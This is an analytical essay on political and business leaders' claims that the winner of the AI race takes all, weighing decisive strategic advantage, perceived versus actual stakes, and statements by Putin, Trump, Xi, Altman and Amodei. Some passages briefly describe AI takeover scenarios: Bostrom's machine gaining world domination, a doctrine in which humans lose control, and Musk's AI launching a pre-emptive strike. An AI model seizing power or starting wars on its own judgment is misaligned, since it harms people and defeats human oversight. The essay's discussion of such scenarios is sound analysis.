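# Leaders' winner-take-all claims about AI and the perceived stakes of rivalry

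## What does it mean to say that the winner of AI takes all?

A winner-take-all claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that the first or leading holder of advanced AI will gain lasting dominance and that the others will lose most of what matters. Political leaders and heads of technology companies have made such claims since at least 2017, when Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The claims usually rely on a race frame, which describes AI development as a contest between states, nearly always the United States and China, with a finish line, a winner and a loser.

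Outside AI, "winner takes all" has a fairly modest meaning. In an American presidential election, most states give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes, however small the margin. But the winner gets only a four-year term, and the losing party can start preparing for the next election immediately. People who talk about winning AI often use the same words to mean different things. Some seem to have a prize of roughly this sort in mind, while others mean that there would never be another contest.

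### AGI, superintelligence and the decisive lead

The stronger claims usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The exact definition varies. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and tests for it with the cognitive batteries that psychologists already use on people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues count systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level or better. Language models mostly drafted that study, and humans checked it. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted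 to their own plans.

This matters to anyone who wants to know where the finish line is. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. That is a gap of 69 years within one survey, and it comes from the wording of the target. (Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than either date.)

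Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The word gained a second meaning in September 2026, when Trump ordered his officials to call AI in general "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) noted that this was likely to be confused with the researchers' term. An American official who now speaks of leading in Super Intelligence may mean chatbots and data centres rather than AI that far surpasses people.

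The idea that a small lead could become decisive began as an argument about machines and had little to do with countries. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits his article with the idea that later writers called the singularity. Alan Turing had made part of this argument in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as expecting thinking machines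 to outstrip us and, at some stage, to take control.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, linked the intelligence explosion to power in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination", or, more loosely, to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The holder could be a machine or a government. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument as treating both as intelligent systems in contest with one another. The outcome depends on how intelligent each system is relative to the others. An intelligence explosion makes one system more intelligent at an accelerating rate while the rest stay roughly where they were, so the first system to go through it probably gains the advantage.

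The winner-take-all argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose that two rivals are one year apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same one-year lead makes the leader 4,096 times as capable. This is a simplification, and it assumes that capability can be measured. *Don't Fear the Reaper* criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a measurable way. But the example explains how people can agree that the United States is only months ahead of China, or only months behind, and still disagree completely about how much those months matter.

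The definition is also stricter than it sounds. An advantage depends on who the rivals are, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than being able to destroy them. Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that, now that several states have nuclear weapons, the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Whether AI could ever do that is disputed. A government with such an advantage might also choose not to use it. In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom observes that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but he doubts that an artificial system would share many of the restraints that hold humans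 back.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says that the winner of AI takes all may be claiming up to four things: that the prize is very large, that only one side can hold it, that the lead will last, and that the contest will be decided soon. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

At the low end, the winner's prize is cheaper goods and a more efficient army. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes several larger prizes. A state might gain a stronger hand in negotiations. It might become sure of eventually winning a war, though with heavy losses. Or it might become able to impose its values on other countries without doing unacceptable moral harm, which he considers unprecedented power. He treats the phrases that advocates of racing prefer, such as "robust military superiority", as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems too quick,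 because Mateusz himself points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was superior by every measure and did not get its way.

Many countries can benefit from the same enormously valuable technology. Electricity transformed every economy that adopted it, and one country's adoption did not prevent another's. Whether AI is like this depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army after its invention. Katzke and Futerman grant that if advanced AI spread gradually, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Bostrom calls the opposite outcome a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contrasts it with a "multipolar" world, in which several powerful agents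 coexist because none gets far enough ahead of the others.

Another question is how long the winner's lead would last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Readers who discussed Bostrom's book online with Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, could not agree whether even this was a decisive advantage. One thought that America could have used its few bombs to dominate the world; another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people expect an AI lead to last. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the side with the better systems also improves faster, so the gap can only widen. The atomic bomb did not give its owner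 this advantage, because a bomb does not help to design the next one.

The last component is timing. Amadori and colleagues found forecasts that put superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. If the contest ends within three years rather than thirty, the follower has little time to copy, bargain or recover from a mistake. Some analysts reject the picture of a single sprint. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a pentathlon, in which an athlete can come fourth in swimming and still win the medal.

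Three invented sentences show how much the answers can vary while the vocabulary stays nearly the same.

| What the speaker says | How large is the prize? | Can only one side hold it? | Does the lead last? | How soon is it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI leadership will bring our country an advantage." | Some gain, of no stated size | No, others may gain as well | The speaker does not say | The speaker does not say |
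| "Whoever leads in AI will set the rules." | Large: technical standards, terms of trade, perhaps the norms of war | More or less, at any one time | As long as the leader stays ahead | The speaker does not say |
| "Whoever gets there first will rule for good." | Nearly everything | Yes | Permanently | The moment somebody gets there |

Only the third sentence is a winner-take-all claim in the full sense. A trade minister could say the first about shipbuilding. Under the second, the countries that come behind can still trade, arm themselves and object to the rules, and one of them may write the rules later. Under the third, they can only accept terms. Trump's four words are compatible with all three, which may be part of their appeal. A listener has to infer which one he means from the rest of the speech or from the budget.

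The third sentence also rests on a premise that speakers rarely state, that the winner controls what it has built. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, two of which disagree about this premise. According to the "dominance doctrine", the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" forecast much the same technical progress but expect humans to lose control of the machines, so that the country that finishes first loses along with the rest. Proponents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all the others.

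Even if the winner of AI would take all, it doesn't follow that a country should race to win. Mateusz separates the premises that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. AI might in principle be able to give a superpower a decisive advantage, yet the United States might be unable to get such AI soon enough for it to be useful. American hegemony might or might not be good. Even someone who accepts that the advantage is possible, attainable and good still has to show that racing remains the best policy after China has reacted to it.

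### What leaders believe and what is true

The actual stakes of a rivalry are what a side would gain by winning and lose by losing. The perceived stakes are what a leader believes the side would gain or lose. Leaders can act only on the perceived stakes, because they have no access to the actual stakes except through their own beliefs and those of their advisers.

In 1578 the English captain Martin Frobisher sailed to Arctic Canada with fifteen ships and brought back more than a thousand tons of ore that his backers, including Queen Elizabeth, believed contained gold. The ore was worthless, so the actual stakes of the voyage were close to nil, but the belief in gold had determined the size of the fleet.

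With AI, nobody may learn the actual stakes until after the decisions that depend on them, and both overestimating and underestimating them have consequences. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a disarming first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis" even if the fears have no basis. They also think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If superintelligence is in fact coming, that would be a mistake, but it might keep the peace for a while, since no one goes to war over something they don't believe in. Similarly, when the newsletter Import AI summarised *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), it answered "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" to the question of whether the race will make war more likely.

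What leaders say about the stakes can differ from both what they believe and what is true. A minister who privately regards AI as just another industry may still speak of a struggle for mastery of the century when he wants parliament to fund a supercomputer. Another may be frightened and say nothing. A speech is therefore good evidence of what the speaker wanted an audience to hear, weaker evidence of the perceived stakes, and almost no evidence of the actual stakes.

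### How rivals read and misread each other

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so it need not reveal what the speaker believes. A used-car dealer will tell you that the engine is sound whether it is or not. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone with different beliefs or aims. If the dealer offers to pay for every repair over the next two years, that is evidence that the engine is sound, because the offer would ruin a dealer who knew it was failing. Governments can send costly signals by deploying soldiers. The American troops stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War were too few to defeat the Red Army, but *credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, describes them as a tripwire, because the Soviets could not attack without striking them and America would then want to fight. A government that did not intend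 to defend Europe would have been unlikely to put its own soldiers at risk there.

Cheap talk can be sincere, but it can frighten a rival even when it isn't. That fear can feed a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. All of them can end up worse off even if none meant to threaten anyone. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense security dilemma to follow from the mere possibility that the first state with superintelligence could take over the world.

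A state that fears it is falling behind may consider a preventive attack, made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A standard case is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon. Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for war that AGI might give a state, to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. A commitment problem often prevents the two sides from striking a deal instead, because nobody can make the side that grows stronger keep its promises afterward.

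In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker is reacting to a much more immediate threat: it thinks its rival is about to attack. Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967 is the usual example, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to strike.

If both sides have reason to think this way, the result is crisis instability, in which each side gains by attacking first if it thinks an attack is likely. For example, an armed householder and an armed burglar might meet on a dark landing, neither having come to shoot anyone. But the householder knows that the burglar may fire out of fear, the burglar knows that the householder knows it, and each round of this reasoning makes it more tempting to fire at once. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear could compound like this even between two rational players who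 understand their predicament. If both wore good armour, neither would need to rush to fire first, and they would have time to talk.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false at first, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a bank run, for example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result. Mateusz sees the same danger in a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. The commission called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. In his reading, China was not then racing for AGI, and an American crash programme might well persuade it to start.

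## What have heads of state and officials said?

Vladimir Putin made the most famous winner-take-all claim about AI to schoolchildren. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he gave a televised "open lesson" from Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch (*National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future*, 2017). Dougherty and Jay (2018), in *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence*, describe him on stage, chatting with teenagers in jeans. Elections were coming, and the German broadcaster DW suggested that the Kremlin might want to show it had not lost control of young people.

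Putin told the pupils that AI was the future of all humankind and brought colossal opportunities along with threats that were hard to predict. He then said, in a translation by the state-funded broadcaster RT, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised to share whatever Russia learned with other nations, according to Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, also gives RT's version, in which Putin compares the promise to how Russia already shares its nuclear technologies. The news site GantNews reports him saying that no particular "pair of hands" should hold a monopoly.

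A promise to share AI the way Russia shares nuclear technology is smaller than it sounds. Russia builds power reactors abroad and usually supplies their fuel, but it doesn't share warhead designs. A country that received Russian AI on the same terms would get something useful but could not easily switch suppliers.

The Kremlin's English text contains only Putin's opening remarks, not his comments on AI. In them, he told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. He added that he was talking about competitors, not enemies. Press reports are the evidence for what he said about AI. Their translations differ in wording, but they agree that he said the leader in AI would rule, called a monopoly undesirable and promised to share.

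Putin also told the pupils how AI might decide a war. He predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender", the Associated Press reported. That has not happened so far in the war Russia began against Ukraine in 2022, in which both armies have lost enormous numbers of drones and built more.

### How the line lost its ending

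Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), dated the day of the lesson, includes Putin's warning about monopoly directly after the "ruler of the world" sentence. Many people who repeated that sentence left out the warning.

Some reporters also added to Putin's words. The Associated Press opened its report by saying that whoever reaches a "breakthrough" in AI will dominate the world, although the words it quotes are about a leader. A breakthrough suggests a point at which the race is won, but a country can lead for years without one. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* added that the country that masters AI would also be the "leader in military might", a phrase that appears in none of the translated quotations. Three days after the lesson, Meyer was correcting "more excitable outlets", which had reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world. By then, Elon Musk had also replied publicly to Putin.

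The short version of the quotation soon became a standard opening for articles. WIRED, in a passage reproduced in CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), joked that Russian pupils had started the year with "tips on planetary domination". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), a scholarly article in the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with the quotation, ending it at "ruler of the world", and credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". Dougherty and Jay open with the same sentences.

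The missing part does not change Putin's view of the stakes. He said he would prefer nobody to get that far ahead, but he still thought the leader would rule the world. The people who shortened the quotation therefore reported the perceived stakes more or less correctly, but they left out his stated intention. A rival government would care about that intention, because it would respond differently to a threat than to a warning. But Russia gave up nothing by promising to share technology it did not yet have, so an American official who read the whole passage would have had little reason to relax.

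### From "leader" to "monopoly"

Putin returned to the subject on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had set up. This time he said that if someone can have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world", according to *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, an English report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

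Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) treats Putin's 2019 statement as a repetition of his 2017 one, but it is a weaker claim, because it says that ruling would require being the only one with the technology, or close to it, rather than just being ahead. Many people who doubt that a lead of a few months would decide anything might accept that a state that alone had advanced AI would be extremely powerful.

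Putin had a reason to talk up the stakes on that occasion. Defense One reports that Russia was about to finish its first national AI strategy, and that he and his ministers had discussed investing up to $1.4 billion over several years. He also wanted private companies to contribute and offered to talk personally to any that hesitated. None of this shows that he was insincere, but a president who is asking for money will tend to mention world domination whether or not it worries him.

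By November 2023, Putin was complaining about a foreign monopoly in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and American companies led in chatbots. Putin spoke that month at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) summarises the speech, in which he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture.

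Here too, the reports overstated the claim. The Moscow Times (2023) wrote that Putin said the West had a "dangerous" monopoly over artificial intelligence, which sounds like the monopoly he described in 2019. But the sentence quoted in TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin* is about the dominance of foreign technology "in Russia". He was objecting to Russians depending on foreign chatbots, and a leader can worry about that without believing that anyone is about to rule the world.

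Russia had reason to worry about dependence on foreign AI. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* cites a Stanford University count of significant machine-learning systems, in which the United States had 16, Britain eight, China three and Russia one.

### Putin revises the claim

On 26 November 2026 Putin spoke at AI Journey again, alongside President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, and brought up the old line himself. The first reports contradict one another. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) says in its headline that the leading country in AI will become ruler of the world, and quotes Putin as saying that he had talked about this ten years ago. A reader would conclude from this article that he had simply repeated himself.

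Putin had in fact said nearly the opposite. According to the state agency Prime's *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026), published four minutes after the Infox.ru article, Putin recalled the claim and then said that the situation had changed radically. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes him at length in English: "Simply possessing even the latest generation of artificial intelligence no longer guarantees technological superiority". TASS reports the same reversal, and the business outlet RBC put it in a headline, *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* ("Putin revised his words about the 'ruler of the world' in AI", 2026). None of these reports is a full transcript, but the quotations in Prime and Pravda.ru match almost word for word, and Infox.ru's version is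 the same statement without its second half.

(The Russian word for "ruler" in these reports is *vlastelin*, which is also the "lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. It has a storybook sound that "ruler" lacks.)

Putin said that the world had changed since 2017, though he did not say he had been wrong then. He argued that to lead now, a country must get people and autonomous systems to work together and reorganise its management, production, economy and social services around that. This is an argument about diffusion, since it treats using the technology as more important than possessing it. TASS also quotes him predicting that AI will stop being an exclusive commodity and become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". If he is right, nobody can ever meet the condition he set for world rule in 2019.

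His fear of dependence had, if anything, grown. He warned that someone abroad could be the one who "presses a button and everything stops working", and in Pravda.ru's account he recalled foreign partners who "simply left" and abandoned a business. He said that models trained on foreign values could influence how millions of people think without their noticing. He also expected AI to become a more powerful tool for causing harm, including in military use. So he still thought a country could lose a great deal by falling behind, though he no longer said the leader would rule the world.

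Russia's weak position in AI may partly explain the change, since a government that cannot win a race has an interest in saying that the race matters little. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) reports that Putin admitted some countries spend far more, then said Russia's intellectual resources were competitive. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because he had told the schoolchildren in 2017 that other countries had better technology and made the grand claim anyway. His later remarks also proposed an updated national strategy and called for AI to spread through every part of the economy, and saying that adoption matters most supports that goal. He may also have changed his mind, and many economists would say his new view is closer to the truth.

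### Washington

American officials named their rival more readily, though they were less inclined to speak of ruling the world. At a technology conference in Washington in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. For some of them, such as advanced chips, he said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

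Sullivan's statement is less than a winner-take-all claim. He didn't say that a large enough lead would end the contest, and a lead that has to be kept as large as possible can presumably shrink. But the goal of a lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point, unlike a lead of "a couple of generations", so a Chinese official who heard it could reasonably conclude that Washington would regard any Chinese progress as a loss.

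Two years later, at the National Defense University in Washington, Sullivan warned that America could have the best AI models and still lose the advantage to competitors who put theirs to use faster. He compared this to having the best team and losing because it never took the field, and he saw it as a reason to hurry. Putin made much the same point in 2026 but drew a different lesson.

JD Vance gave his first big speech abroad as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, to an audience that included heads of government and technology executives. Most people remember the line "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance said it would be won by building, and mentioned power plants and chip factories. He later said that he was not dismissing all safety concerns and that America wanted to work with the countries in the room, but those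 remarks got less attention. Vance assumed that the AI future is something one wins, but the prize he described was mostly industrial.

He came much closer to a full winner-take-all claim that May, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance answered that he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he wondered, might Americans find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."? (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China.)

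Vance's second answer is more revealing than the speech. He was speaking at some length to a sympathetic interviewer and raised the frightening possibility to explain why he was unsure about a policy, which looks more like his actual reasoning than a slogan does. He still posed it as a question, not a prediction, so quoting only the word "enslaved" misrepresents his uncertainty as a firm belief.

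In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, President Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry. In July 2025 he told technology executives and investors in Washington that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. By September 2026 his claim had become "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Trump repeated the claim to reporters on 4 December 2026. According to RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026), he said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, and he also called the chip the most powerful weapon in the world. The agency printed the remarks in Russian, so his English wording may have been a little different. It also reminded readers of the new official meaning of "superintelligence", so he may only have meant the existing competition in models and chips.

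Trump went on to say that the United States was ahead of China, partly because of the chip company Nvidia, and that everything at Nvidia depended on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a lasting prize, because a lead that depends on one executive could end when he retires.

### Beijing

Xi Jinping has never said in public that the leader in AI will rule the world. He made his best-known early statement about AI on 31 October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Communist Party. Xi called AI a strategic technology that would pull other technologies along, as a lead goose does its flock. He said developing it faster would help China win the initiative in global technological competition.

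Xi also speaks of winning, but he means winning the initiative (*zhudongquan*), which is the ability to act on one's own plans instead of reacting to someone else's. A chess player can win the initiative, lose it ten moves later and get it back. Xi's claim is therefore compatible with a competition that never ends, and several countries could in principle have enough of the initiative to run their own affairs.

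At another Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to face up to the gaps between China and the leaders in AI, to rely on China's own strength and to keep a firm hold on the initiative in both developing and governing AI. He also said that AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity. At the AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he emphasized cooperation to a foreign audience and spoke against AI as a "solo performance".

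China's cooperative language may be aimed partly at foreign audiences, because a country that its rival has cut off from the best chips gains from the principle that nobody should keep AI to themselves. But Xi had used the line about a public good in front of the Politburo before it was used in Shanghai. That is only moderate evidence of what he believes, since the state news agency Xinhua publishes summaries of these study sessions and everyone in the room knows that it will. What the Politburo says about American intentions when no summary is planned would be much better evidence, but outsiders don't have it.

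### Other capitals

The winner-take-all claim is awkward for leaders of countries that are further behind, because it would mean they had already lost. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe had come too late and said that global leadership was "still up for grabs". A month earlier, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said that Britain must act fast to win the global race.

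Starmer spoke of "winning the race" while launching a plan to attract data centres and investment. He meant something like doing well, as it is hard to believe that he expected Britain to overtake the United States and China and impose its will on both. His speech shows how far talk of a race can spread without the belief that originally made it frightening, that the winner could impose its will on the others.

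### What the statements have in common

A winner-take-all claim has four parts: the prize is very large, only one party can hold it, the winner's lead lasts, and the contest is decided early. Readers can check each part against what each speaker said.

| Statement | How large is the prize? | Can only one side hold it? | Does the lead last? | How soon is it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, September 2017 | Rule over the world | Yes, though he calls a monopoly undesirable | Not stated | Not stated |
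| Putin, May 2019 | Rule over the world | Yes, because he assumes a monopoly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | A large advantage in national security | Only one side can be ahead at a time | Only if America works to keep it | Not stated |
| Vance, May 2025 | Escape from domination by China | Implied | Implied by "enslaved" | Soon enough for a pause to be risky |
| Trump, December 2026 | "Winning", with no further description | Implied by "race" | Not stated | Not stated |
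| Xi, October 2018 and April 2025 | The initiative in technology | No | No, a country must keep hold of it | Not stated |
| Putin, November 2026 | Less than he once thought | No, nobody will be able to monopolise AI | Possession guarantees nothing | Not stated |

The table's column on whether the lead lasts offers the weakest evidence that world leaders believe in a decisive strategic advantage. Only Vance implies that the loser could never recover, and he put it as a question. Nobody in the table gives a date. The leaders mostly describe how much the winner would gain, and their listeners add the ideas of permanence and a deadline from what they have read elsewhere about superintelligence. For example, within days of the Yaroslavl lesson, Meyer connected Putin's warning, which did not mention speed, with Nick Bostrom's fear that one project might race so far ahead that its competitors were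 "left in the dust".

Leaders in the three countries also express different fears. U.S. officials of both parties have said they fear China will get ahead, although Sullivan talked about the size of a lead, while Trump talks about victory. Xi speaks mostly of dependence and lost initiative, and he rarely describes an end to the competition. Putin made the largest claim at first, but his position is now closer to Xi's, and he wants Russia to have its own models so that nobody can switch them off.

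These fears are asymmetrical. China and Russia could each have all the independence they ask for without the United States losing its own. But if Washington aims to stay as far ahead as possible, it can succeed only to the extent that Beijing fails. Even a Chinese leader who doubts that AI will ever let anyone rule the world may have to plan for an American president who says that whoever wins AI wins.

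## What have the heads of AI companies said, and what do they gain by it?

Elon Musk replied to Putin on Twitter on 4 September 2017, three days after the lesson in Yaroslavl. He wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI, rather than a president, might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely path to victory. Musk was worried about the contest itself and did not say what the winner would get. At the time he co-chaired OpenAI, which he had helped found as a non-profit laboratory two years earlier.

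Most of the executives and investors who took up the subject later were more worried about losing. (Musk started a competing AI company of his own, xAI, in 2023.)

### The case for winning

Marc Andreessen runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published an essay against regulating AI for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its main claim about China, that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" while the West does not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* leaves out the second "AI", so that China wins "global dominance". That is a larger claim, because a country can dominate an industry without dominating other countries, as Japan once did in consumer electronics. But Andreessen also wrote that China sees AI as a tool for controlling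 its population and intends to spread it across the world, so he probably had more than market share in mind. He borrowed his strategy from Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War: "We win, they lose."

A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at far greater length in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which runs to about 165 pages. Extrapolating from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, he predicted AGI by about 2027. He argued that huge numbers of AI systems could then do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, which would speed up the development of every other technology, including weapons. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology a couple of decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost very few soldiers.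 He thought a lead of months in AI might open a military gap of that size. He concluded that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations.

Aschenbrenner also wanted America to lead for safety reasons. He argued that a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment, which it could not do in a close race.

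Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think Aschenbrenner captured the essence of the pro-racing view. They say it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or will. They add that a race needs a finish line, and that only a decisive advantage seems to provide one. Nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because a country that falls behind in GDP can always catch up. Aschenbrenner argues for all four assumptions. Most of the businessmen who use the same vocabulary argue only for the third, about security, and assume the rest.

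Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described two possible futures in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, one in which America and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He wrote that there was no third option. As evidence that others understood the stakes, he quoted Putin's line that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but left out Putin's warning about monopoly. Altman asked for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on exporting AI, and new international norms. He said much less about how a lead in AI would turn into control of the future.

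In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Transformer reports that a code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that the country that builds new technology into its armed forces fastest and best wins. By that standard, a country with only the second-best AI laboratory could win if its military adopted the technology faster and better than others did. Scale had signed a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022 to help with this kind of adoption.

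### How a temporary lead might last

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and now runs it, has set out his reasoning more carefully than Altman or Wang. He did so mainly in two essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote the second in response to the alarm over DeepSeek's model. Put together, the argument goes like this:

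1. AI companies are trying to build what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview, he compares it to 10 million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. He expected something like this in 2026 or 2027.
2. A state with such a workforce would grow faster and do better science. It could also analyse more intelligence and control swarms of drones.
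3. Building it takes millions of advanced chips. America and its allies dominate the supply, so they can influence whether China has enough.
4. If China gets the chips, both countries will have powerful AI. Amodei doubts that this would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a very large industrial base.
5. If China doesn't get them, the democracies will be ahead on their own, at least for a while. Since AI systems can help to build better AI systems, they might turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage".

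Much of the case for export controls depends on the fourth step, which is easy to overlook. Without it, a tie would be acceptable. Someone who thinks America and China could live with equal AI, as they live with each other's nuclear missiles, would have less reason to keep chips from China, even if the other four steps are right.

Amodei hedged the fifth step, writing that it was unclear whether the lead would last and claiming only that it might. His winner-take-all claim is therefore weaker than Aschenbrenner's, and much weaker than the one in "America Must Win the AI War."

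Amodei also describes a political route from a temporary lead to a lasting one, which he calls an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay its rivals. *On War*, a student paper about an AI arms race (Ye, 2024), quotes the aims as "a clear advantage" in AI and, through it, "robust military superiority". The coalition would use that superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to any country that supports it. As more countries accept, the holdouts become isolated, until even the worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

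The entente could work without an intelligence explosion, since it relies on a bargain. But the bargain has a commitment problem. A government that stops competing gives up its means of objecting if the coalition later changes the terms, so it has to trust the coalition's future leaders as well as its present ones. The democracies would also have to agree on which countries count as democracies and what each is owed. The events of 1991 are not an entirely encouraging precedent, since Russia later became dissatisfied with the terms.

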